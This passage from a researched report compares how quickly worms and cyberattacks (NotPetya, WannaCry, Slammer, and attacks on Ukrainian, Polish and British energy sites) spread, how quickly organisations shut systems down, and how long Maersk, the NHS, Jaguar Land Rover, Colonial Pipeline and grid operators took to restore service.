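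Better numbers are available for the American drug maker Merck because it sued its insurers, which put the details in the court record. The worm reached about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds of the first infection, according to Stibbe's *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails*, a law firm's summary of the case. Stibbe puts the total after five minutes at 20,000, while SC Media reads the same record as 20,000 more, which would make 30,000. The malware eventually infected over 40,000 of Merck's computers and spread to at least 64 countries, according to New Jersey Courts' *Merck Co Inc et al vs Ace*.

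If the worm started from a single machine at Merck, it needed about 13 doublings to reach 10,000, or one every seven seconds. Infecting half of the 40,000 then took up to another three and a half minutes, whereas the basic equation predicts about ten seconds. The equation assumes that every machine can reach every other equally easily, but real company networks have slow links and remote offices. The slower spread hardly helped Merck, since five minutes is still too short for most people to do anything useful.

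Adam Banks, then technology chief at the shipping company Maersk, said that NotPetya infected 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers there within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect", according to Computer Weekly. These figures are approximate at best, since the same article later puts Maersk's total at 6,200 servers, fewer than the 7,000 supposedly infected.

Maersk's reaction took much longer than seven minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025) describes how the company's operations centre reported that some offices were failing to come online and others were suddenly logging off. Banks, the former CISO, checked for national holidays and unusual weather before he decided to shut down the network. These checks were sensible because such problems usually have an ordinary explanation. WIRED describes employees running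 down hallways within half an hour, shouting to colleagues to turn off or disconnect their computers. Disconnecting the whole network took more than two hours.

NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the rest of the world within hours. A single computer in Maersk's Odessa office exposed the company's worldwide network. By about 9 a.m. local time, lorries were stuck outside Maersk's terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey. The same happened at 17 of the company's 76 terminals, though the computers on its ships were unaffected. The worm also hit FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express, the food company Mondelēz and the building-materials company Saint-Gobain, and it spread back to Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft.

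### Why people could respond to one and not the other

The doubling rule allows a direct comparison of the outbreaks. The figures for WannaCry and Merck are the rough estimates above.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | A one-minute delay early on | A one-hour delay early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, across the internet | 37 minutes | 2% more infections | 3 times as many |
| WannaCry, across the internet | about 25 minutes | 3% more | 5 times as many |
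| Slammer, across the internet | 8.5 seconds | about 130 times as many | nearly all vulnerable machines infected |
| NotPetya, inside Merck | about 7 seconds | about 400 times as many | nearly all vulnerable machines infected |

WannaCry spread slowly enough that someone who came home from lunch and read about it in the news could still make a difference. It had to cross between thousands of separately run networks, and victims in one country could warn people in others before the worm had reached everyone. Someone without access to an infected machine could also take a single action that worked on most copies at once.

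There was no such interval within a single company's network. The machines were closely connected and often shared the same weaknesses, and NotPetya hit every office at nearly the same time. By early afternoon, ISSP's founder, Oleh Derevianko, was telling every executive who called to unplug their network immediately, even if that meant shutting down the whole company. He told Greenberg that it was already too late for many of them.

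Maersk's experience counts against the switch-off assumption. The company owned its computers, had staff sitting in front of many of them, and had an undisputed right to turn them off. Disconnecting its network still took about 17 times as long as the worm reportedly took to infect it.

Worms can also cross the internet too quickly for anyone to intervene, as Slammer did, and WannaCry may have spread much faster inside organisations than its worldwide average. In each case, the outcome depended on whether people could act within a few doublings, which depended partly on how the networks were laid out. Steinberg and colleagues argue that Maersk would have suffered far less if it had divided its network into separate parts. Its IT staff had planned and budgeted for a security redesign, but the company never carried it out.

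People had more time to act before the outbreaks than during them. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the weakness that WannaCry exploited, 59 days before the worm appeared and 105 days before NotPetya. A fix for the weakness that Slammer exploited was available more than six months before that worm appeared, but the engineers responsible for Davis-Besse's plant computers did not know it existed. Installing Microsoft's 2017 fix would have stopped WannaCry, but NotPetya could also spread to machines that had it. Organisations could not count on installing a fix in time once a worm was spreading. During the Code Red outbreak, most affected machines took sixteen days to get the fix.

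## What stopped the spread and how long rebuilding took

Halting an attack, removing it and restoring the service can take very different lengths of time. WannaCry mostly stopped doing damage on the day it appeared. The disruption to English hospitals lasted about a week, and seven months after the attack, infected computers around the world were still trying to spread the worm.

### The web address that halted WannaCry

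On each machine it reached, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address. The worm stopped if the address answered, and otherwise locked the machine's files and kept spreading. Nobody owned the address until Hutchins registered it at 4:03 p.m. British time on 12 May 2017.

He registered the address to count victims. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* he explains that he tracked malware for a living and had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year so that infected machines would contact his server. TechCentral quotes him as recalling 5,000 or 6,000 systems connecting in the first minute and 200,000 within an hour. The second number is hard to reconcile with data from his employer, Kryptos Logic, which counted about 100,000 internet addresses over the first two days, although many machines can share an address.

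For more than two hours, Hutchins did not know he had stopped the worm. A researcher at Cisco asked him for his copy and could not get it to run, which puzzled them both. At about 6:23 p.m. British time, Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other addresses. Five minutes later, the employee reported that registering the address had set off the ransomware and locked everyone's files. A researcher at another security company had just posted that registering the address had stopped the ransomware. Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine, and nothing happened. He then blocked the address and ran the worm again, and it locked the machine, which confirmed the other researcher's conclusion.

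If Hutchins had believed his employee and taken the address down, the worm would have started spreading again. He could rule out the employee's claim because he had a spare machine on which to test the worm with and without the address working.

How much of this was luck depends partly on how luck is defined. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that someone was bound to register the address, because researchers do this routinely. Kryptos Logic also objects to calling it an accident. But registering an address usually only lets researchers watch an outbreak, and here it ended one. The worm's makers may have included the switch so they could stop the worm if it got out of hand, though Hutchins thinks it was a botched attempt to hinder researchers. Either way, the defenders did not build it, and they had nothing like it when NotPetya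 appeared six weeks later.

### Why the address had to stay online

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the registration had prevented more than 100,000 potential infections, but warned that it "will not remediate infections that have already occurred", according to eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. Files the worm had already locked stayed locked. Recorded Future's *WannaCry Ransomware Analysis* reports that the switch also did not work on some company networks where machines could not reach the address directly.

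The switch also did not fix the weakness that let the worm in. WannaCry kept reaching unprotected machines and stopping when the address answered, so their owners saw nothing wrong. Kryptos Logic suspected that many owners assumed their machines were safe and left them unprotected.

All those machines now depended on one address. Within days, attackers tried to knock it offline with floods of junk traffic, some of it from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. Kryptos Logic's staff worked through the night to keep the server running, with help from Cloudflare, Amazon and others. Kryptos Logic thinks a failure in the first 48 hours could plausibly have let the outbreak resume.

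Defenders could also turn the worm back on by mistake if they blocked the address it contacted, which looked malicious. Kryptos Logic believes that some internet providers and network administrators did block it for a time, which put their own machines at greater risk. Hutchins credits the National Cyber Security Centre with helping to prevent anyone from mistaking his servers for the attackers'.

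Two weeks after the outbreak, the number of contacts was still growing, and Kryptos Logic judged that most came from new infections and reinfections. In December 2017, seven months after the outbreak, it put the total at about 900 million blocked attempts, with at least 100 million contacts a month. A few neglected computers can produce many attempts, so these totals don't show how many machines were infected. In July, a single American cloud provider appeared to account for six million contacts in two days.

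The December data also show that large organisations struggled to get rid of the worm. At least 250 companies, each worth more than $1 billion, had contacted the address over 1,000 times. Kryptos Logic attributes this partly to technicians setting up new computers from old copies of Windows that lacked Microsoft's fix. A new computer could catch the worm from a nearby infected machine before installing its updates.

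Altered versions of WannaCry appeared within two days. In *WannaCry New Variants Detected* (2017), the security researcher Matt Suiche describes registering the address that one of them used. By his count, this stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading that version. Two years later, the security company Sophos reported that researchers had shut down a small number of variants this way.

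It is less clear whether a version with no kill switch spread that weekend. Recorded Future reported that one did, based on private conversations with researchers. Suiche dismissed a file, apparently the same one, as a false positive that researchers had uploaded to a scanning service. WannaCry could still stop machinery fifteen months after Hutchins registered the address. In August 2018, a variant forced the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to shut down several factories.

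### A week of disruption in English hospitals

Hospitals in England began reporting problems late in the morning of 12 May. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by Britain's public-spending auditor, gives a timeline of the response. The emergency team at NHS England, which oversees the health service, first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m. NHS England declared a national major incident at 4 p.m., three minutes before Hutchins registered the address. It did not decide to lead the response until 6:45 p.m., when the switch had been working for more than two and a half hours.

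The Department of Health had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally. Hospitals did not know whom to tell, and some called the police. Many could not email the national bodies, because the worm had hit their systems or they had turned their email off. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead, and the auditors heard that this worked well.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46, more than half of those disrupted, reported no infection, though some had a few infected devices. The National Audit Office attributes their disruption mainly to precautions against the attack. Some had shut down their own systems or disconnected from the national health network, often because central advice had not reached them in time. Others relied on records or test results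 from an infected trust that had shut its systems down.

NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations but excluding follow-up outpatient appointments and cancellations identified after 18 May. It estimated a total of 19,494 from the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments, and told the auditors that it did not plan to establish the actual number. At least 139 patients urgently referred for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. Nobody counted cancelled appointments with family doctors, although the worm infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

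Emergency care mostly continued. Of the 25 infected trusts that run acute hospitals, 20 kept treating urgent cases throughout the weekend, two of them with outside help. The other five had to divert some patients, and two hospitals were still diverting patients on Tuesday 16 May. NHS England ended the emergency response at 5:30 p.m. on Friday 19 May, a little over a week after the first reports.

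Full restoration took at least that long, because trusts also had to restore data and type in whatever staff had written on paper while the computers were down. The auditors give no date for the end of that work. The timing of the attack helped, because most family doctors' practices close at weekends and technicians had two days to protect the practices' computers before Monday. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had installed the necessary fixes.

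### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya had wrecked most of what it could reach by the time Maersk disconnected its network. Paying the ransom would not have helped, because nobody could recover the files. The company hired the consulting firm Deloitte, set up an emergency centre in Britain and flew in technicians from around the world. As many as 600 people worked there at a time, according to Steinberg and colleagues.

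They soon found backups for most individual servers, but could not find a copy of the directory that recorded the network's structure and which users could access which systems. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, held that directory. Maersk had set them up so that any one could be restored from the others, but had not planned for losing all of them at once.

Staff in Britain called hundreds of colleagues in offices around the world and eventually found one intact copy, in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm could reach it. Maersk's deliberate disconnection came too late to protect the other copies. The internet connection in Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

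The company restored its ports first, within days, and its booking systems soon after. It took more than a week for terminals around the world to work with "any degree of normalcy". Technicians rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though employees waited nearly two weeks to get their computers back. Full recovery took almost two months.

Rebuilding 49,000 machines in ten days meant averaging about 200 an hour around the clock. That was fast, but it took roughly 2,000 times as long as the worm reportedly took to infect the company.

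Maersk kept trading during the rebuild. Staff kept records on paper and took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts, while ports found temporary power for refrigerated containers. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then the company's chairman, said it lost only 20% of its shipping volume during the outage. If that is right, Maersk carried most of its usual volume while most of its computers were down, so the ten-day rebuild is a poor measure of how long customers went without shipping.

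Snabe put the cost to Maersk at $250 million to $300 million. Some Maersk staff reportedly thought this was too low, and the figure leaves out losses at other firms. The head of one American trucking association estimated that truckers alone had lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody reimbursed. A White House assessment put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

Early estimates of such losses tend to be incomplete. In December 2017, Kryptos Logic listed $135 million in lost revenue for Merck and at least $300 million for FedEx. In 2021, Steinberg and colleagues put the losses at $870 million for Merck and $400 million for FedEx. The Merck figures differ partly because the earlier one covered only lost revenue.

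### Jaguar Land Rover shuts itself down

Unlike Maersk, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) may have switched off its systems before an attacker could disable them. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 2 September, JLR said it was "proactively shutting down" its systems and that production and sales had been severely disrupted. Its later results (JLR, 2025) refer to production stoppages that the company "initiated".

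Production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped on 1 September, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). On 23 September, JLR extended the pause to 1 October. On 25 September, 24 days after production stopped, JLR said that it could process more invoices again and that its parts warehouse, which supplies dealers worldwide, was returning to full operation. This partial restoration helped suppliers and people whose cars needed repairs, but JLR was still not making any cars.

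The factories began to reopen on 8 October, 37 days after they stopped. JLR (2025) announced the day before that workers would return first to the plants that make engines and batteries, to metal stamping, and to the body and paint shops at Solihull. Car assembly in Slovakia and on the Range Rover lines at Solihull would follow later that week. Halewood did not yet have a restart date. A car factory has to restart in order because each stage needs parts from the ones before it. According to JLR (2026), production returned to normal by mid-November, about ten and a half weeks after it stopped.

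JLR also had to establish whom it could trust on its own network. Palmer (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Ashish Shrestha, then JLR's head of information security, had more than 30,000 employees come on site to reset their passwords. He had seen no sign that attackers had taken over staff accounts in general, but an attacker who did control an account could have reset its password remotely. JLR still had to rule this out after shutting down its systems, because a shutdown does not show who had been using them.

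The most widely quoted estimate puts the loss at £1.9 billion, or between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion once uncertainty is allowed for. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, and it covers more than 5,000 UK organisations, including suppliers and dealers. The centre estimates that while the factories were shut, JLR made almost 5,000 fewer vehicles a week in Britain and lost £108 million a week in profit and fixed costs. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff.

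These are model results from October 2025, and at least one assumption turned out to be too pessimistic. The centre assumed that production would climb steadily from 8 October and reach normal in early January 2026. A steady climb over that period loses the equivalent of about 6.4 weeks of output, compared with about 2.6 weeks for a climb that ends in mid-November. At £108 million a week, the difference is around £400 million for JLR alone. This estimate ignores later overtime to catch up, which the centre also modelled, but the true total is probably lower than £1.9 billion unless other costs were higher than expected.

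JLR's accounts give smaller figures. The company recorded £196 million in direct costs from the attack for July to September. In the following three months, revenue was 39% lower than a year earlier and the company lost £310 million before tax and exceptional items. JLR (2026) attributes these results to the attack, but also to the retirement of old Jaguar models, a weaker Chinese market and American tariffs.

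Nobody outside JLR can say whether the shutdown prevented more loss than it caused. The losses from stopping are fairly visible, but estimating what it prevented would require evidence that JLR has not published. The Cyber Monitoring Centre infers from the decision to shut down that there was at least a significant risk of attackers reaching the systems that run the factories, and notes that JLR has released unusually few technical details.

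The 2021 shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shows that restarting can take much longer than stopping. On 7 May an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network, and staff shut down the entire pipeline within about an hour and a quarter, although the company had no evidence that the attackers had reached its control systems. The company began restarting the pipeline five days later and reported normal operations on 15 May.

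### Comparing the times

| Case | Halting the attack | Removing it | Partial restoration | Full restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, England's NHS | 7 hours 19 minutes from the first known infection worldwide | Unfinished worldwide after 7 months | Most emergency care never stopped | More than a week |
| NotPetya, Maersk | Over 2 hours to disconnect the network | About 10 days, by rebuilding | Within days at the ports | Nearly 2 months |
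| Colonial Pipeline | About an hour and a quarter from the ransom note to shutdown | No public date | 5 days | 8 days |
| Jaguar Land Rover | No public time | No public date | 24 days for parts, 37 for manufacturing | About 75 days |

Where the time is known, people halted the attack or shut down the equipment within hours. Restoration took days to months, and acting sooner did not reliably shorten it. Maersk acted after the worm had finished spreading, yet had its ports working again within days. JLR acted early enough to describe its shutdown as proactive, but its factories were idle for more than five weeks. Maersk probably recovered faster partly because a port can move some containers using paper records, while a modern car factory can do very little without computers.

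The steps also happened in different orders. Hospital staff and dockworkers restored some service by hand before anyone had cleaned the computers. JLR kept its factories closed while it checked which systems and accounts it could trust. Many machines that WannaCry reached after its kill switch was active never lost service, and their owners never fixed the vulnerability.

The expected losses from a shutdown affect the decision to switch off a system before anyone has confirmed an attack. JLR's managers could estimate what an idle factory would cost them each week, but not what the intruders would do if the factories kept running. Colonial lost five days of deliveries from a pipeline that nobody had shown to be compromised. Operators who expect losses like these have a reason to wait for better evidence, but during a fast outbreak even a few minutes' delay can affect how much can be saved.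 The switch-off assumption therefore requires people who are willing to lose the system for days or weeks in response to an early alarm that may be false.

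## How power was restored after attacks on electricity grids

The Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 restored service much faster than Maersk or Jaguar Land Rover did, even though the attackers had taken over their control systems. Most customers had electricity again within six hours, but the companies then went without much of their automation for almost a year.

### The blackout of 23 December 2015

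At about 3:30 p.m., operators at the distribution company in Chernivtsi saw their cursors moving by themselves and opening breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy, the attackers hit Kyivoblenergo, which supplies the region around Kyiv, at about the same time, and the company in the Ivano-Frankivsk region half an hour later. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, instead put Ivano-Frankivsk first, at 3:30 p.m. The order is uncertain, but US investigators who interviewed staff at all three companies also concluded that the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other.

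Early counts of the customers and substations affected were too low. Kyivoblenergo's first update suggested that about 80,000 customers had lost power, but the total rose to about 225,000 once it was clear that three companies were involved. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016), in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, give a public count of 27 disconnected substations and warn that it is probably too low. The true number must be higher, because they also list 30 at Kyivoblenergo alone. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial incidents, put the number above 50 in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016).

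Kyivoblenergo's substations were disconnected for three hours. Sobczak and Behr report that the blackout across the three companies lasted less than six hours in most places. Lee and colleagues rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because only a small share of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly. But they expect that the companies saw it as serious.

The attackers had been preparing for much longer. Lee and colleagues estimate that they had access for more than six months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory considers it likely that they first gained access in May 2014, about 19 months before. The six-month estimate is safer because the longer one relies on deceptive emails that one of the companies received that May, which are weak evidence that anyone was inside the network. ICS-CERT traced such emails back only to March 2015 and called their connection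 to the blackout unclear.

Somebody could have noticed the intruders during those months. ICS-CERT found that better monitoring at one company would have alerted administrators weeks before the attack. The ICS-CERT team visited six Ukrainian organisations that the attackers had entered, three of which suffered no disruption. Only one of the six followed the team's recommended monitoring practices, and it was among those three. This suggests that monitoring helped, but one organisation is too few to show that it did.

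The operators noticed almost as soon as the breakers began to open. They could watch what the attackers were doing but could not use their own keyboards or mice. According to Lee and Conway in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, by the next day the companies were telling outside specialists that they suspected a cyberattack.

Idaho National Laboratory dates "full comprehension" of the attack to about two months later, when the US Department of Homeland Security published a formal account. That date is reasonable for outsiders but seems far too late for operators who had watched someone else switch off their substations. Outsiders had reason to be careful, and Lee and colleagues admit that their own team was privately sceptical at first because industrial companies often wrongly blame reliability problems on malware.

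So the companies probably recognised what was happening within minutes, or hours at most. This didn't prevent the loss of power, because the operators had already lost control of the equipment when the first signs appeared.

### How staff restored power by hand

Opening a breaker cuts the power without damaging the line, so closing it again restores the power. A control-room operator normally does this remotely, but the attackers had disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, and the companies took their control systems offline. Engineers therefore drove to the substations and closed the breakers there.

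The companies in effect switched off the system that the attackers were using. This was possible because people could do its most urgent job without it. The companies also lost less by switching it off because the attackers had already wrecked much of their remote control over the grid.

None of the companies had a plan for an attack like this. ICS-CERT attributes the quick recovery to their experience of running the grid by hand. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate, object to calling the six-hour recovery a defensive success. In their view, the operators did well because they already knew what to do after a lightning strike or an equipment failure, and the same skills worked after an attack.

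Local conditions also limited the harm. Many Ukrainians had lived with electricity rationing for years after independence, and hospitals and important government buildings kept backup generators. Sobczak and Behr add that the day was unusually mild, with highs above 10°C across much of western Ukraine. Six hours without power would have been more dangerous in a normal December.

The time needed to restore power manually depends largely on the number of sites to visit and the number of crews available. If attackers disconnect 50 substations and each takes a crew one hour, including travel, ten crews can finish in five hours, but two crews need 25. Automation makes a shortage of crews more likely, because a company that controls its substations from one room needs fewer people in the field. Those people also get less practice.

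ICS-CERT warned in March 2016 that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation than Ukraine's did. It recommended that companies prepare and rehearse plans for running or safely shutting down their equipment while the control system is actively interfering. The warning is a judgement by people who had interviewed the Ukrainian staff, and it doesn't include a measured restoration time for any American utility. A large utility might make up for its reliance on automation with more crews and spare parts.

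Manual operation kept the power on but fell well short of normal service. On 7 March 2016, 75 days after the blackout, all three companies were still running under what ICS-CERT called "constrained operations". They had to replace some damaged communications devices that neither field staff nor the manufacturer could repair, and decide when to trust their networks again. Lee and Conway give no end date but say the companies lost their automation for almost a year. If they are right, full restoration took more than a thousand times as long as the blackout.

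### The Kyiv blackout of 2016

On 17 December 2016, attackers disconnected about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's power consumption, at the Pivnichna substation. The outage lasted an hour, according to *Industroyer* (2026), a set of university lecture notes from OT Security Notes.

The 2016 attack was more automated than the 2015 attack. Lee and Conway estimate that work which took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 could now take 45 seconds, which would be 60 times faster. But opening breakers faster does not make them slower to close, and customers waited less time for their power in 2016. One likely reason is that the 2016 attack affected a single substation, while the 2015 attack affected more than 50.

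The outage may also have lasted only an hour because the attackers made a mistake. When researchers first analysed the malware in mid-2017, most people saw the attack as another attempt to cut the power and delay its return. Dragos later argued that the blackout was meant to be only the first step. The attackers also tried but failed to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Dragos thinks they most likely wanted to cause physical damage.

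If Dragos is right, a quick recovery could have been dangerous, because staff would have been reconnecting equipment that lacked its usual protection. Repairing physical damage to a transmission station could also have taken far longer than closing a breaker. In that case, the one-hour outage measures only how long people took to recover from the part of the attack that worked.

Researchers recovered a tool for disabling the relays, SecurityWeek reported, so the attempt to disable them is fairly well established. The attackers' purpose is much less certain, because it is inferred from their tools and the order in which they used them. Joe Slowik, the Dragos analyst behind the theory, said that these "strongly indicate" an aim beyond a blackout of a few hours, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*.

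No damaged equipment has been found that would confirm Dragos' theory, and the attackers may only have wanted to make recovery harder. They could also have been testing what their software could do, as a Ukrainian security specialist suggested about the 2015 attack. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper on the malware, calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done. Either a failed attempt at destruction or a test would explain that. Dragos' theory is plausible and fits the known sequence of events, but it remains one company's interpretation.

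### Two attempts in 2022

Ukrainian officials said in April 2022 that they had stopped an attack on the grid before it cut any power. Another attack caused an outage on 10 October, and the attackers damaged office computers two days later. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, date the intrusion to June 2022 or earlier and estimate that the attackers may have had access to the control system for up to three months.

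The power was out for less than a day, according to SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year*. A more exact figure might not mean much, because Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure on the same date, including in the victim's city, and the effects of the intrusion would be hard to separate from those of the missiles.

The timing may have been deliberate. One of the attackers' files was dated 23 September, and Proska and colleagues think the attackers could have been ready up to three weeks before they acted. They had too little evidence to say whether anyone had coordinated the intrusion with the strikes. The public learned these details in November 2023, thirteen months after the outage.

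### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Their only aim was destruction, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team.

The distribution companies lost contact with the wind and solar sites and could no longer control them remotely. The sites kept generating electricity because wind turbines and solar panels can run without a constant connection to the distribution company. The substations that connect such sites to the grid usually have no staff, so if the attackers had also stopped generation, people might have had to travel to 30 places to restart it.

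CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but says that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. This is hard to reconcile with one Polish minister's early statement that the country had come "very close to a blackout", reported in The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026). The later investigation supports Tusk's statement for the wind and solar sites.

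Suspicious activity at the large heat and power plant began in March 2025, about nine months before the attack, and the plant's security software recorded some of it. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attackers were responsible for the activity in the spring and at the end of the year. On 29 December, the attackers launched software meant to destroy data. The plant's security software blocked it on more than 100 machines where it had already started running. It also stopped a second attempt later that day, and customers kept their heating.

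In August 2026 the public learned of another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 to 25 December | Attackers explore the plant's network |
| 29 December, about 5:30 a.m. | Their activity that day begins |
| About 7:00 a.m. | The attack on the control systems stops a steam turbine and a water treatment system |
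| About 7:30 a.m. | Staff begin recovery work |
| About 10:10 a.m. | The attackers' last observed activity in the plant |

The plant's staff started repairs within about half an hour but did not know they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and treated the stoppage as a possible attack too. An engineer who could see only this plant had a reasonable explanation for the fault, as the engineers at Natanz probably did when their centrifuges broke.

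The staff repaired equipment for more than two and a half hours while the attackers were still in the network and could have interfered. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff could make the repairs without a correct diagnosis because they had backups of the controllers' programs, which they loaded after resetting the affected controllers.

At 7:30 a.m. nobody at the plant knew there was anything to investigate. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The investigation then took more than three months. Staff have a good reason to reset machinery when they want it running again, even though investigators need them to leave it alone.

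The attack on the smaller plant stopped a turbine, so it counts as a cyber-physical incident, unlike the near miss at the wind and solar sites.

CERT Polska calls the outage there "short-term" but doesn't say how long it lasted, or how long the wind and solar sites took to regain remote control. Dragos researchers quoted by The Record said the attackers disabled key equipment "beyond repair". The owners would have had to replace it, so some of the recovery can't have been quick.

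### A British generator in July 2026

The British government has confirmed that a cyber incident affected a small electricity generator. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said nobody lost power and there was no threat to the wider grid. He called the generator "tiny" compared with what most people think of as a power station (Envirotec, *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*, 2026).

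The Telegraph, which broke the story on 22 August, is the source of the claims that the generator was offline for four days and that the hackers had links to Iran. The government has not publicly endorsed the link to Iran. The BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times also covered the incident, but SecurityWeek notes that such stories relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so they add little independent support for the four-day figure.

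eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Iran-Linked Cyberattack Shuts UK Power Generator for Four Days* (2026) reports that staff worked for the whole four days to restore operations. The generator's name and location are still secret, so outsiders can't check the duration against its output. If the reports are right, the machine was out of service for at least 16 times as long as most customers were without power in Ukraine in 2015. The British public noticed nothing, because other generators supplied the electricity.

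### Why the three times differ so much

A dash in the table marks an interval that none of the accounts above dates.

| Case | Access before the attack | Outage | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | More than 6 months, possibly 19 | About 3 to 6 hours | Almost a year |
| Kyiv, 2016 | – | About 1 hour | – |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least 3 months | Less than a day | – |
| Poland, wind and solar sites, 2025 | At least 3 weeks at some sites | None | –, with some equipment beyond repair |
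| Poland, large heat and power plant, 2025 | About 9 months, if the same attackers were responsible | None | – |
| Poland, smaller heat and power plant, 2025 | 11 days | Brief stoppage, no loss of supply | – |
| British generator, 2026 | – | 4 days according to press reports, no loss of supply | – |

Only the 2015 attack has figures for all three times. Its long intrusion, short blackout and even longer repair may not be typical, but each has an identifiable cause.

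The attackers needed time to learn how the equipment worked. The three Ukrainian companies used different systems to manage their grids, and Lee and colleagues think the attackers studied each of them before acting. The attackers had no need to hurry while they went unnoticed. The dates from October 2022 suggest that some of the time before an attack may also be spent waiting. Attackers do not always need months of access, since those at the smaller Polish plant stopped its turbine 11 days after their first recorded activity there.

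The blackout was short because the power lines still worked. Engineers only had to reach the substations and close the breakers. They could do this without finding out how the intruders got in, rebuilding a computer or knowing who was responsible. Closing breakers would not restore power after an attack that destroyed transformers or turbines, which is why Dragos' theory about the 2016 attack matters even though that blackout lasted an hour.

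For a full repair, the companies had to do the work that the engineers had been able to skip, which meant obtaining new devices, restoring wiped computers and working out which parts of their networks were safe. They probably also had less reason to rush, since their customers already had electricity.

The three companies were still relying on their fallback, running substations by hand, when attackers sent more deceptive emails to Ukrainian energy companies in January 2016. Sobczak and Behr found no sign that these emails led to another blackout. If one had occurred, engineers could have gone back to the substations, but if there had been too few engineers to cover them all, the companies would have had no working automation to rely on.

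## Triton and the attack on an automatic shutdown system

In 2017, attackers tampered with the emergency shutdown system at a Saudi refinery. The system then stopped the refinery, which led to their discovery. In the Ukraine attacks, by contrast, the attackers switched equipment off themselves, and engineers had to switch it back on.

In March 2019, the energy news service E&E News identified the victim as Petro Rabigh, a huge refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) also names it. But *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the American research organisation MITRE, says that nobody has confidently identified the company.

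### What the safety system was for

The controllers the attackers reached included some that protected the plant's burners and sulphur recovery equipment. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the first investigation, said the worst case was an explosion or a release of hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas.

The safety instrumented system was there to prevent such accidents. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), such a system may halt rotating machinery or cut off the flow or heating of gas, usually in a way that stops the ordinary control system from continuing. It acts without an operator's approval. E&E News compares it to a household circuit breaker.

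The safety system is separate, so it can overrule an ordinary control system that has failed, such as one that keeps heating a vessel that is already too hot. Separation also protects against intruders. CISA's *HatMan*, a US government report updated in 2019, warns that an attack that degraded the process and the safety system together could hurt people unless other protections were in place.

Dragos notes, though, that sharing a network with other systems saves money and gives companies useful data from the safety sensors, so safety systems often have more connections than they should, including some that operators don't know about.

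The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh had three processors that ran the same program and voted on each result. If one disagreed with the other two, the controller stopped using it. Designers of such equipment also prefer stopping to continuing when something is wrong. Many safety controllers fail safe, meaning they can put the plant into a known safe state even if their main processors fail or they lose power.

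### The shutdown in June

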